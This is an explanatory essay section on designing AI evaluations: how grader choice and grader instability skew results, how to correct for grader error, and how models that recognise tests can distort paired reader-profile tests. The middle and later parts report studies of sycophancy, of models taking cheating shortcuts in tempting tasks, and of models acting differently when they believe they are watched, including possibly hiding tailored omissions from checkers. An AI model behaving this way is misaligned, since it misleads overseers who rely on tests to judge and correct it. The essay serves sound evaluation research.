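*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) shows how much the choice of grader can matter. It studied how five models respond to criticism of their reasoning. A model counted as "discerning" if it abandoned fewer than 25% of its correct answers and fixed more errors than it introduced, and as "sycophantic" if it failed on both counts. GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2 graded identical responses. With GPT-4o as the grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 17.1% of its correct answers and fixed 30 more errors than it introduced, which made it discerning. With GPT-5.2 as the grader, it abandoned 33.3% and introduced 11 more errors than it fixed, which made it sycophantic.

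Three of the five models changed category when the grader changed. Llama 3.3 70B was discerning and GPT-4o was sycophantic under both graders. Chang and Geng conclude that the weaker grader hid the problem. That is plausible, but a stronger model can be wrong too, and comparing both graders with human experts on a sample would provide better evidence. Fixed cutoffs also make the shifts look larger, since a small change near 25% can move a model into another category.

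For caveats, the developer can test the grader directly by deleting known warnings from some answers and checking how many deletions the grader notices. The grader's report can then be corrected:

true share missing = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Developers should make this correction separately for plain and technical answers. Suppose 20% of caveats are missing for both readers, and the grader has a false alarm rate of 5% for both. If it detects 90% of the missing caveats in technical answers but only 50% in plain ones, it will report 22% missing for the expert reader and 14% for the lay reader. The developer would conclude that the model is more careful with lay readers, when it omits caveats equally often for both. Correcting each figure with its own error rates gives 20% for both readers.

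Graders can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models grade the same answers ten times, with settings that should have removed the randomness. Depending on the grader, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still changed from one run to another. The highest rate exceeds the 7-point excess in the 200-question example. The changes mostly averaged out in overall rankings, so they are a bigger problem for decisions about single answers. Ayyagari recommends using more than one grader and running each at least five times. Reruns don't replace the check with deleted warnings, because a grader can be consistently wrong.

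#### Models that notice the test

A paired test is useful only if the model treats the imaginary readers as it would real ones, but a capable model may well recognize an exam question with a reader profile as a test.

On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Chinese AI models are learning to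 detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated.

Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, though one would expect models that try to look good to do better there. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and a wrong description moved them in the opposite direction from a right one.

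An informal experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from adding one line that told the model its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. In a task that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. The two findings may also be compatible, since the line both discloses the test and hints at what it measures.

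A model can distort a paired test by inferring its purpose. If both profiles appear in one conversation, the model could easily infer that the test is for consistency, so each prompt should go into a separate conversation. A model that wrongly infers that the developer is testing how well it adapts to its readers might tailor its answers more than usual.

The paired design does offer some protection. If a model becomes more careful with both readers to the same degree when it suspects a test, the difference between them stays about the same. The result suffers only if the suspicion affects one reader's answers more than the other's, for example because the model restores the warnings that it usually leaves out for managers. A developer can look for this by running all the pairs twice, with and without a line that mentions a test:

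observation effect = verdict excess without the line − verdict excess with it

The developer can do the same subtraction for the omission gap. If the gap is 30 points without the line and 5 with it, the model has probably been hiding its tailoring from people it believes are checking. If the gap is the same both times, the developer has learned less, because the model may have suspected a test in both cases.

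In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's own measure, awareness of a test shaped at least one choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's. But Anthropic didn't report whether those choices made the models look better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

Observation can also change style without changing substance. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates among copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious, and varied who was presented as watching. When the observers were presented as people evaluating the copies, vocabulary variety rose by 24% to 25% over a debate. When they were presented as researchers who were only an audience, it rose by 17.7% and the messages were longer. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo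 measured variety as distinct words divided by all words, a ratio that tends to fall as texts get longer, so the smaller rise and the longer messages may partly be the same effect. Such changes in style could lower a similarity score even when the content is the same, but they should affect a comparison of claims less.

Developers of popular chatbots could avoid much of this problem by taking questions that people really asked, with their permission, changing only the signs of expertise, and having the model answer again. These prompts would look like ordinary use because nearly all of their text would come from it. The developers would still need experts to establish the right answers and the decisive caveats.
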